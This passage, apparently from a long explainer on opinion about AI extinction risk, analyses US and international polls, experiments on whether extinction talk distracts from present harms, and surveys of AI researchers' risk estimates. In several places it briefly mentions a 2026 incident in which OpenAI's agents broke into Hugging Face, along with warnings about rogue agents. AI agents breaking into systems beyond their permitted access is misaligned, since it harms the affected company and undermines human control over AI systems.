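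The survey had no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the rise. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves were as common as they observed than if people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the cause could have been a persuasive argument, social pressure, or the effect of thinking about extinction for an hour. To separate these, the organisers could have randomly sent half the audience to a talk by a well-informed sceptic and surveyed everyone again a month later.

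Of 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have had less settled opinions and been easier to influence. Respondents also became more confident on average, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that people really changed their beliefs. But a well-delivered talk can make people more confident whether or not its argument is correct.

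### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If warnings about extinction raise fear, they might also draw attention away from harm that AI already does. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI companies misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, likewise urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

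*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms into two steps. The talk must have certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and those effects must then cause the distraction. Either step could fail. ChatGPT may have caused the investment first and the worry about extinction afterwards, and more investment doesn't necessarily make people forget about biased software. But the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation.

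Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people stop caring about present harms when they read about extinction. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, another saw five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

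The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

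One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely.

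This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge. It is much stronger than the before-and-after studies because it includes a random control group. But ratings can't fully measure attention. A person can rate every risk nine out of ten but have time to write to a politician about only one. Participants also read only five short items, whereas the critics are worried about years of headlines. Hoes worded the conclusion cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems.

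The experiments also couldn't test what legislators, regulators and funders do, which is what Hanna and Bender care about most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. Parliaments have limited time to debate AI, so debating extinction leaves less time for biased software, even if voters care about both.

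Government actions in 2023 could support either side. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as extreme risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Nobody can know from these examples what either government would have done if no one had talked about extinction.

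### Jobs and children

Making people more afraid does not necessarily make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored about zero if people picked it as most and least compelling equally often.

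Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular one could lower its score a lot, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. But existential risk did poorly in so many groups that the wording of its messages is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

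People may believe that AI poses an existential risk even if messages about it don't mobilise them. A warehouse worker might think there is a 20% chance that AI will end humanity and a 60% chance that it will take her job. She might choose the message about jobs every time because the loss would be hers and would come sooner, or because she thinks a petition could protect jobs but not stop a superintelligence. Her answers would put existential risk last, even though 20% is a very high estimate. The method makes people choose between worries and doesn't measure how strongly they hold each one. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

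Disbelief probably explains some of the result, though. Trippenbach's group also cites research in which the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. The test didn't ask respondents how likely they thought each danger was, so nobody can tell how much of the low score comes from disbelief rather than a sense of distance or helplessness.

The group offers three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. It admits having no direct experimental evidence for any of these in the case of AI. The first explanation fits the group's own results rather badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but did better than messages about extinction. Lack of experience is more convincing, because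 people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, but most of their images of an AI takeover come from films.

Those films may even reduce fear. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that killer robots and heroic rescues make a takeover seem like a problem for superheroes instead of governments. This is hard to test by asking people. Few of the Americans who rejected the Statement on AI Risk mentioned science fiction, but films may have made the idea seem silly to others without their realizing it.

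Even the winning theme may not get people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

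## How many people worry that AI could end humanity, and how has that changed?

Polls in 2026 found that between about a quarter and about three quarters of Americans worry that AI could end humanity, depending on the question. Many more people say they are concerned about extinction than call it likely, so comparing polls that asked different questions can't show whether worry is growing. That requires asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, notes that long-run comparable data on opinion about AI are rare.

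### One question, asked since April 2023

The best series of polls on extinction comes from YouGov, a company that surveys members of its own online panel. Since April 2023, it has occasionally asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure.

| Survey dates | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
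|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), an unusually large survey that found 46% were concerned. YouGov repeated the question a few days later, after a different set of questions, and got the same result. When it asked again in November, the share was slightly lower. The late 2024 figure comes from a report by MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, and both 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

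Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, which is too much to be chance. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is less certain. YouGov puts the margin of error for the June survey at about 4 points. If the March survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, just under the observed rise.

The first survey took place when ChatGPT was about four months old and more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. Concern may have faded as these events left the news, though the polls can't confirm that. Some of the change seems to come from people making up their minds. Between April and November 2023, the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, while the share who weren't sure fell from 13% to 11%.

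The later rise came as Americans became more pessimistic about AI in general. In December 2024, 34% expected its effects on society to be negative, compared with 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov. The figure was 46% around the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026), so this pessimism had stopped growing before the incidents of the summer.

In another YouGov survey, published by March 2026, 41% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. The question didn't mention AI, and some respondents were surely thinking of nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't belong in the series.

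In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern was also higher among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never used them (37%). Age may explain part of that gap, since young people use the tools more. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents.

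### The new split between liberals and conservatives

In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI could end humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise would add roughly five points to the national figure, provided nobody else changed their mind.

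Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports the same split in a longer series, which tracks the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew has results for every year since 2021, though the question isn't about extinction. Independents are grouped with the party they lean towards.

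| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Overall concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has barely moved since. Democrats, who were less concerned than Republicans in 2023, are now more concerned, mostly because of changes among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

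Pew did its 2026 survey in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The summer's incidents therefore can't have caused the split, though they may have widened it.

More likely, voters are taking cues from politicians. Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency in January 2025, has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction. Concern among Democrats was 46% in both 2023 and 2024 and then rose five points in each of the next two years, which fits this explanation. Changes in the technology alone don't explain the rise very well, because Republicans saw the same changes and became less concerned. But Republican concern had begun to fall before Trump returned to office, so his presidency can't be the full explanation.

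Democrats have also become more pessimistic about jobs. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought so. Liberals' growing fear of extinction may therefore be part of a broader dislike of AI and the companies that make it, and have little to do with arguments about superintelligence.

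### The polls of autumn 2026

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

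The 17% probably overstates how many American adults are all but sure that AI will destroy humanity, given that most people still save for retirement. Some respondents probably chose the strongest answer to show alarm, and online surveys always include a few people who click carelessly. The 63% is easier to accept, but a "moderate" risk could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

The political gap was smaller in this poll than in YouGov's. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), from a conservative outlet, breaks down these answers. In each group, 17% thought destruction was almost certain. Most of the gap was in the next category, a significant risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

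Pollsters also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity are sincere. About half of Americans thought so, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. However, Quinnipiac University Poll found later that month that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, the highest figure of the season. This included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, while 11% were not concerned at all. The question is easier to agree with than YouGov's because it asks only whether AI could threaten survival, and people can worry about a threat they expect humanity to overcome.

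In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, the lowest figure of the autumn (ABC's report, carried in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). This is fairly close to the 37% in Politico's poll who called the risk significant or almost certain. The 33% is the best evidence of how many Americans think the risk is large, because Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling and people can't volunteer for it.

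The party gap was wide here, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk. When an Economist/YouGov poll from 18–21 September asked about AI's risks in general, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Majority concern about AI predates the headlines of September 2026. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future. Politico asked a different question, so the two polls can't be used to measure a change.

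### Did the events of 2026 cause the worry?

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, several current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and some researchers resigned. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Trump rejected the idea. Politico's poll began the next day. Quinnipiac's came out at the end of the month, and its press release opened with the recent warnings about rogue agents.

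These events may have frightened people, and the rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys also suggests this. But the order of events is weak evidence, partly because news prompts pollsters to ask the question. Nobody had asked Politico's question in June, so there is nothing to compare September's answers with.

The available polling comparison shows little sign of a sudden change. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March, up 11 points from April 2025. That rise came before the break-in, the resignations and the weeks of warnings. In September, after those events, the figure was 53%.

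This comparison is limited because a break-in at a software company need not change what people expect from AI in daily life. Someone could decide in August that AI might one day kill everyone and still find it useful for recipes, so fear of extinction may have risen while answers about daily life stayed the same.

The YouGov series isn't much help either, because a lot else happened in the fifteen months between its June 2025 survey and September 2026. Data centres and jobs became issues in the midterm election campaign, AI systems improved, and liberals were already growing more hostile to AI. If the incidents had frightened people regardless of politics, conservatives should have become more worried too, but their 44% is almost the same as in 2023. The news may have alarmed them while Trump's dismissals reassured them, but two polls can't show whether these effects cancelled out.

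To find out whether an incident made people more worried, a pollster would need to interview the same people before and after it and record who had heard about it. If worry rose more among people who followed the Hugging Face story than among similar people who missed it, the story would be a much better explanation than the passage of time.

The warnings continued after these polls, so any effect on American opinion would appear only in later surveys. In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Later that month the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic compared the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 to a coin toss, unless companies slow down substantially. The Asian Age reported his warning in India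 in *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

### Worry without priority

Most American voters who think AI will probably end humanity don't treat it as a top political issue. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues.

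Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two priorities, while another 25% thought extinction likely but ranked AI lower. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 divided by 27) gave AI that priority, barely more than the 6% of all voters who did. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had little effect on what people wanted politicians to work on.

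Voters who didn't name AI as a top issue may still care about it. The question allowed only two issues, so a voter who ranked AI third, after prices and health care, would count as not caring. Another might leave it out because they think extinction is a century away or that no politician could prevent it. And many people probably say "likely" when a pollster asks and don't think about it again that week.

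Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with the end of the constitutional right to abortion, which was unpopular in polls, though they gave little sign of how strongly voters would react once it happened in 2022. If he is right, AI's low ranking could change quickly after a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a good test because few voters lost anything by it.

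Pollsters get very different answers when people can support action on AI without ranking it above other issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC in October that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Bulgarian article *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо*. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politico's respondents preferred a pause to continued development by 48% to 31%.

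Most people do not consider extinction the most serious danger of AI. ABC/Post/Ipsos pollsters asked about the risk of several outcomes.

| Outcome of the growth of AI | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can't make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

This order makes sense if people are judging how likely each outcome is, since the first four have begun or are easy to imagine. People can consider extinction the worst outcome without thinking it probable. Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears, which first included questions about AI in April 2026, also found strong fear of ordinary harms. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid of AI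 damaging politics, the third most common fear. Corrupt officials came first at 61.1%, and a world war involving the United States came second at 58%. AI damaging the economy was seventh, at 49.7%.

In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid of its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. YouGov found the opposite pattern for extinction in 2023, when frequent users were more worried. Either the typical user has changed in three years, or familiarity with AI goes along with some fears and not others.

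The gap between belief and everyday worry existed in 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, within days of YouGov's first two surveys, and asked how much they worried in daily life about negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all. Many of the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity must therefore have seldom thought about it.

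### AI beside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

Some of the concern about AI probably reflects a general willingness to say "somewhat concerned" rather than a fear of AI in particular. In the second survey of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and about one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion. An alien invasion concerned 25% of Americans, compared with 46% for AI.

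In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adults a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick up to three as the most likely.

| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Picked among the three most likely, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Asteroid or meteor | 37% | 22% |
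| AI (with robots in 2025) | 46% | 16% |

The two columns measure different things, so the fall from 46% to 16% does not mean that fear of AI collapsed. The rankings are more informative. More people were concerned about AI than about asteroids, but fewer picked AI than asteroids as a likely cause of extinction. Similarly, in the 2023 survey, AI ranked fifth of nine causes by concern but seventh when YouGov asked whether each was at least somewhat likely to end humanity.

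In Rethink Priorities' poll from the same month, people could choose only one cause. The poll estimated that 42% of adults would choose nuclear war and only 4% AI, which ranked last of the five specific threats, behind even pandemics at 8%. This is the lowest share for AI in any of these polls, but the other polls asked less strict questions.

These lists can also mislead about who is worried. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, the opposite of the split in the 2026 concern questions. The main reason is probably climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked. Respondents could make at most three choices, so Democrats had fewer left for AI, just as Reform voters in Britain may have had more. Opinion has also changed since then, so some of the reversal could be real.

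Among adults under 30, 21% chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Despite the change of format, this is roughly the same two-to-one ratio YouGov found when it asked about concern in 2023.

### Outside the United States

People in other Western countries also put AI low on such a list. YouGov used the list in several Western countries, and between 9% and 16% of people in each included robots or AI among their three choices. Nuclear war came first everywhere, with between 53% and 65%. The American figure of 16% is at the top of the range for AI, but the surveys' margins of error could account for much of that range.

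General unease about AI is common in Britain. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, while 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The survey didn't specify a particular danger, so the 41% can't be compared with YouGov's American series, even though the numbers are close. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the September warnings, suggests that unease also grew in Britain during 2026.

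In the latest survey, the polling company Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The question was not about extinction. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% considered the fears definitely justified, 41% probably justified and 31% exaggerated. The newspaper says that more than 60% found them justified, but its figures add up to 59%. The survey was conducted online from 3 to 6 November 2026.

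Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, unlike in the American surveys. Among Russians over 60, 68% considered the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. Age by itself therefore doesn't explain why young Americans worry more about extinction. The difference could come from the question or from the country, and asking Russians YouGov's question could separate the two.

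## What risk do AI researchers report when surveyed?

Pollsters usually ask the public how worried they are about AI, but the main surveys of AI researchers ask for the probability of a catastrophe. In the most recent of these surveys, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. When another team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk. These results are compatible because the questions were different, but citing only one of them would be misleading.

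### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, from 2016. Researchers had to assume that there would one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher put 5% on extremely bad effects, for which the survey gave human extinction as an example. In 2022 Grace's team added direct questions about extinction.

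AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth survey and lists the earlier ones. The forecast dates in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the new results.

| Survey | Researchers | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
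| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for "extremely bad" effects) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

A different team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found them more optimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median respondent gave a 2% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. It also reports that 11% of respondents were certain AI's effect would be good, giving no probability even to a neutral one. The paper suggests these respondents may be overconfident.

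### Four questions about the worst outcome

In 2023 Grace's team gave each researcher one of three wordings of the extinction question at random. Nearly everyone also answered the older question about five effects. The table gives the results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
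| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | About 2,700 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The ranges in the last column are inferences. Across the three direct wordings, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. The 51% must belong to the question about control, because the other two questions had a median of 5%, so no more than half of their answers could be higher than that. Some summaries say these respondents put the risk "above 10%", but that can't be right for the control question, because its median was 10% and no more than half of the answers can be above the median.

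Researchers gave higher estimates for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Perhaps researchers find a disaster easier to believe in when the question mentions how it might happen.

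AI Impacts reports that 68% of the researchers surveyed thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good effects than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

It is also unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the method, says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Several researchers mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Grace's team deliberately broadened the question to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity, and accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

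### What changed in the newest survey

Grace's team ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, during the public argument about rogue agents and resignations. The announcement wrongly calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The list on the same page shows that the 2023 survey had almost twice as many respondents.

On the general question about future AI advances, the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3%, up from 16.2%. Across all three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

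The doubling makes the change look larger than it is, because people tend to give round numbers. If 48 out of 100 people answer 10% or more and the rest answer 5% or less, the median is 5%. If three of them then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The mean rose by only 2.1 points. If about half of the 1,489 answered the general question, as in 2023, and their answers varied about as much as they did then, the margin of error for the difference is also about 2.1 points. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the evidence is not strong.

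Respondents remained divided on how fast AI should develop. Asked which speed would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The share who wanted much slower development rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more on safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more than it does.

Researchers answered the survey long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show how they reacted to the events of 2026. It probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where Grace's team finds participants.

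### Do researchers believe in an intelligence explosion?

Grace's team has asked researchers how likely Good's argument is to be broadly correct, though no survey in the series asks whether they believe in "the singularity". In the version of the argument given in the question, AI systems do nearly all research and development and so speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

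In 2016, 12% of the researchers rated the argument quite likely, 17% likely and 21% about even, while 24% rated it unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half therefore gave it at least a roughly even chance, and in 2022 that share was 54%. Researchers thus take the idea seriously, but in these results it has never had the support of a large majority. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same from one survey to the next, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

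Surveyed AI researchers were more doubtful about a very fast takeoff than a slower one. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress around the world in those two years. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that technological progress would have sped up dramatically by then. Most researchers seem to expect an enormous change that takes decades.

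This is the closest measure of expert belief in a singularity, but it covers only part of the idea. A researcher could accept the argument and still expect wonderful results, as Kurzweil does. The questions also don't cover Vinge's point about prediction or the possibility of machines taking over.

The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, another 21.4% expected it within two years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen. The definition was fairly loose. A system needed only to help create a better version of itself and be able to repeat the process with little human intervention, so some respondents may have been thinking of the coding tools they use every day.

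When Cybernews asked whether a self-improving system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% of respondents found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. The survey had few respondents, so the first figure has a margin of error of about nine points. People can also find a disaster plausible and still think it unlikely.

Two answers in the newest AI Impacts survey suggest that nobody should rely much on researchers' dates. The median date for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task was 2042. For automating every occupation, it was 2098. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know exactly why.

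### What worries researchers most

Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to answer the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she and her colleagues sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. She read most of them herself and acknowledges that the categories depended on subjective judgement.

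Malicious use ranked first among respondents' concerns, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%, below bias, privacy and hype. Some respondents rejected comparisons to science fiction films. One was worried about how people use fairly stupid AI, not about a "SkyNet-like scenario", and another complained that people talk about AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

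The 3.4% depends partly on how UCL divided up the answers. UCL had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). An AI Impacts survey would count severe and permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Combined with the 3.4%, these four categories make up at most 12% of answers, which would be slightly more than malicious use. The actual total is probably lower because the shares for all the topics add up to about 137%, so some answers were counted more than once. Dividing the answers differently would also raise the share for ordinary dangers. Karanam found that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

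Researchers can give a median 5% probability of extinction even if few of them name it as their top worry, just as the hypothetical warehouse worker could put her job first and still see a high risk that AI ends humanity. If 100 researchers each see a 5% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of mass unemployment, their median for extinction is 5%, but all 100 may name jobs as their top worry, leaving 0% who name existential risk.

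The UCL answers may still indicate how much weight researchers give to their own estimates. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 400 million deaths. Anyone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would almost certainly put extinction first, and evidently few researchers do. The rest may think the danger is too distant to act on, or they may not trust a number they came up with in a few seconds.

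The newest AI Impacts survey found a similar ranking. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information such as deepfakes, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer, 46%, were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, even though the respondents' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%. The 46% is far higher than UCL's 3.4% because respondents could call every danger a serious concern instead of having to choose one.

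In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 other experts gave a similar ranking when they picked the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems, the closest of the leading areas to an AI takeover, were close behind at 21.6%.

Karanam presents the UCL result as a correction to media hype about extinction. It does correct the impression that AI researchers think about little else, but it doesn't show whether they are concerned about the existential threat at all, which is what Karanam asks in her title. The survey question was about their biggest worry, and researchers who named something else could still be concerned about extinction.

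### Do researchers worry less because they know less?

Field studied why experts disagree so much about the risk of AI catastrophe. He found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, and suggested that this gap in knowledge significantly influences how they judge the risk. But the correlation he found was weak, at -0.23. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so knowing the term "instrumental convergence" accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in opinion among his respondents.

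The much larger 2023 survey allows a rough test of his explanation. Researchers reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" or "a little", which meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low estimates, this group should have given noticeably lower ones. AI Impacts reports that the group's median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

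The difference is in the same direction as Field's result but looks small. The test is imperfect because someone can think a great deal about AI and jobs without ever reading about instrumental convergence. Medians can also hide differences when so many people answer 5%. Neither survey can separate cause from effect. A better test would be to teach safety concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and then compare the two halves' estimates.

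### Does the survey exaggerate the danger?

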